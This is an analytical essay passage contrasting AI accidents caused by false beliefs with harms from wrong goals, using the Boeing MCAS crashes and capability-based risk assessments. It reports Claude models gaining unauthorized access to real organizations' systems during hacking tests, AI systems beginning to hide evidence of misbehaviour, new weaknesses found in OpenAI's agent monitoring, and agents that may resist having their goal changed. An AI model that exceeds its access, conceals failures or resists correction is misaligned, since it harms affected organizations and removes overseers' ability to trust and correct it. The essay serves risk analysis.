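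### When an accident is a catastrophe

The harm from "accidents due to incompetence" depends on what the agent controls and whether anyone can undo its actions. A courier who reaches a closed bridge loses a few minutes. A coding agent that moves files to a folder that doesn't exist can lose them for good, and an agent that runs a chemical plant could cause far more harm with an equally simple mistake.

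Using many copies of the same agent adds to the danger. Suppose a firm has 1,000 vans, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 vans fail on a typical day and the firm can cover for them. If all the vans run the same software with the same false belief, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 may fail at once on three or four days a year.

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with flight-control software called MCAS, is a well-documented case from outside machine learning. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the plane's nose down. It used only one of the plane's two sensors to measure this angle.

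On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down although the plane was flying normally. The pilots raised it again more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

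MCAS had learned nothing and had no beliefs in any rich sense, so the accidents weren't cases of capability misgeneralization. In a trained agent, the equivalent would be a failure of perception. But the accidents show how much harm a system can do while carrying out the purpose its designers gave it. The pilots could have kept flying if the software had shut down instead of continuing to operate.

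MCAS also undid the pilots' corrections, though it had no goal of resisting them. Whenever they raised the nose, it waited five seconds, received the same false reading and pushed the nose down again. On the same plane's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. MCAS did nothing to prevent this, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal might have anticipated that the crew would cut the power.

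An agent that keeps its goal may pursue a harmful plan more persistently than MCAS did, because it can look for new ways to carry it out. A courier whose van won't start delivers nothing and does no further damage, but one who believes workers left the barrier up by mistake may drive around it onto a bridge that can't bear the weight.

### When models mistake the real world for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something similar in language models. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the models believed the instructions, they were doing their assigned task but were wrong about where they were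 doing it.

It is disputed whether the models believed them. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose list of complaints is discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A model that carried on despite clear signs of a real network would be a different case from one that saw no such signs, but the organizations whose systems the models entered suffered the same intrusion either way.

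The false information came from the test's instructions, so these are not clear cases of misgeneralization even if the mistakes were honest. They do show that capability can make an honest mistake worse, because only a model that is able to break into a computer can do so by accident.

### Does scale cure one failure and worsen the other?

A commenter under *2-D Robustness* suggests that capability failures may go away as systems get larger, while alignment failures get worse. If so, researchers should focus on preventing wrong goals, because ordinary progress will correct false beliefs.

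Some evidence supports the first half. CoinRun agents failed less often after training on more levels, and KataGo evaluated its looped groups better with more search. But KataGo was already superhuman, and years of further training have not fully removed the weakness. Some false beliefs also don't come from a lack of ability. However much a courier learns about this year's streets, the council can still close a bridge next year. A more capable courier should notice sooner and find another route faster, which shortens the failure but doesn't prevent it.

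A lower failure rate can also lead to more failures in total if people respond by giving the agent more tasks. Suppose the rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and people give the agent 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000. The number of failures rises from 10 to 100. The tasks are probably more important too, because people hand over important work only to systems they trust.

The second half of the claim could mean that wrong goals become more common or that each one does more damage. Whether they will become more common is disputed. It is more plausible that each will do more damage, although a better model of the world doesn't make every wrong goal more harmful. The recommendation example shows why experience with weak systems may be misleading. A system too weak to get past the second row of the table would look like a complete success, with utility up from 16 to 20. A stronger system with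 the same goal would continue to the last row. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Incompetence as a safeguard

If a wrong goal is dangerous only in a capable agent, a lack of capability offers some protection. Assessments of current systems rely on that protection. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

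The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used this reasoning a year earlier, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as a reason to think sabotage risk was low.

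Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, a 2% chance that it could carry out a catastrophic plan if it had one, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

If the model becomes much more capable and the 2% rises to 80%, the risk becomes 40 times as high, at 0.8%, even though the goal is no more likely to be wrong and the safeguards are no worse. To bring the risk back down, developers would have to make the product of the other two factors 40 times smaller. In practice the safeguards would probably get worse too, since a more capable model is better at getting around them.

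The limit already seems to be lifting. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is.

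METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Once a developer can no longer rely on a model's limited capability for protection, it has to show that the model's goals are sound or that the safeguards would hold if the model tried to defeat them. Either is harder than showing that a model fails a test. The developer may also not know when the model has become too capable for this protection to work. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but the company acknowledges in the report that they might have more than it believes.

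Incompetence doesn't protect against accidents in the way it protects against wrong goals. Weak hacking skills limit the damage an agent does from either a false belief or a wrong goal, but poor judgment about whether a network is real makes accidents more likely. If hacking skills improve before that judgment does, accidents may become more damaging before they become less frequent.

### Severity, detectability, recoverability and trend

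The table treats a simple breakdown separately, because much of the case for calling capability failures harmless rests on it.

| | Breakdown | Intended goal, false belief | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Usually a failed task, but grave if safety depends on the agent working | Any harm the agent can cause without foreseeing it | Any harm the agent can cause, foreseen or not |
| **Detectability** | Usually obvious | Good if someone checks the results, poor if they rely on the agent's report | Poor if the agent behaves well while people are watching |
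| **Recoverability** | Needs repair or retraining | Often needs one fact, though the damage may be permanent | Needs a new goal, which the agent may resist |
| **Trend with capability** | Rarer per task | Probably rarer per task, but each case can do more harm | Frequency disputed, and each case can do more harm |

An agent with a false belief has no reason to hide its failure, but it may not know it has failed. It can honestly report a delivery that never arrived, so people have to check whether the package is there. Checking can be difficult even when the agent hides nothing. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth dated from January 2026 and was found only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

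An agent with a wrong goal might also hide what it is doing. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. That month it also reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents during three weeks of testing. An agent with the intended goal could hide a mistake too, for instance if training had rewarded it for reporting success. But it would then have a second aim, to look successful, so the failure would no longer be only a failure of means.

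The clearest advantage of false beliefs over wrong goals is that they are easier to correct. A firm that learns a bridge is closed can correct every copy of its courier with one message. But even a simple repair can take a long time when lives depend on it. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each steep reading, but US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months before approving the new version. A repair also comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic. For an agent that controls something hazardous and acts faster than people can step in, a false belief may be as dangerous as a wrong goal.
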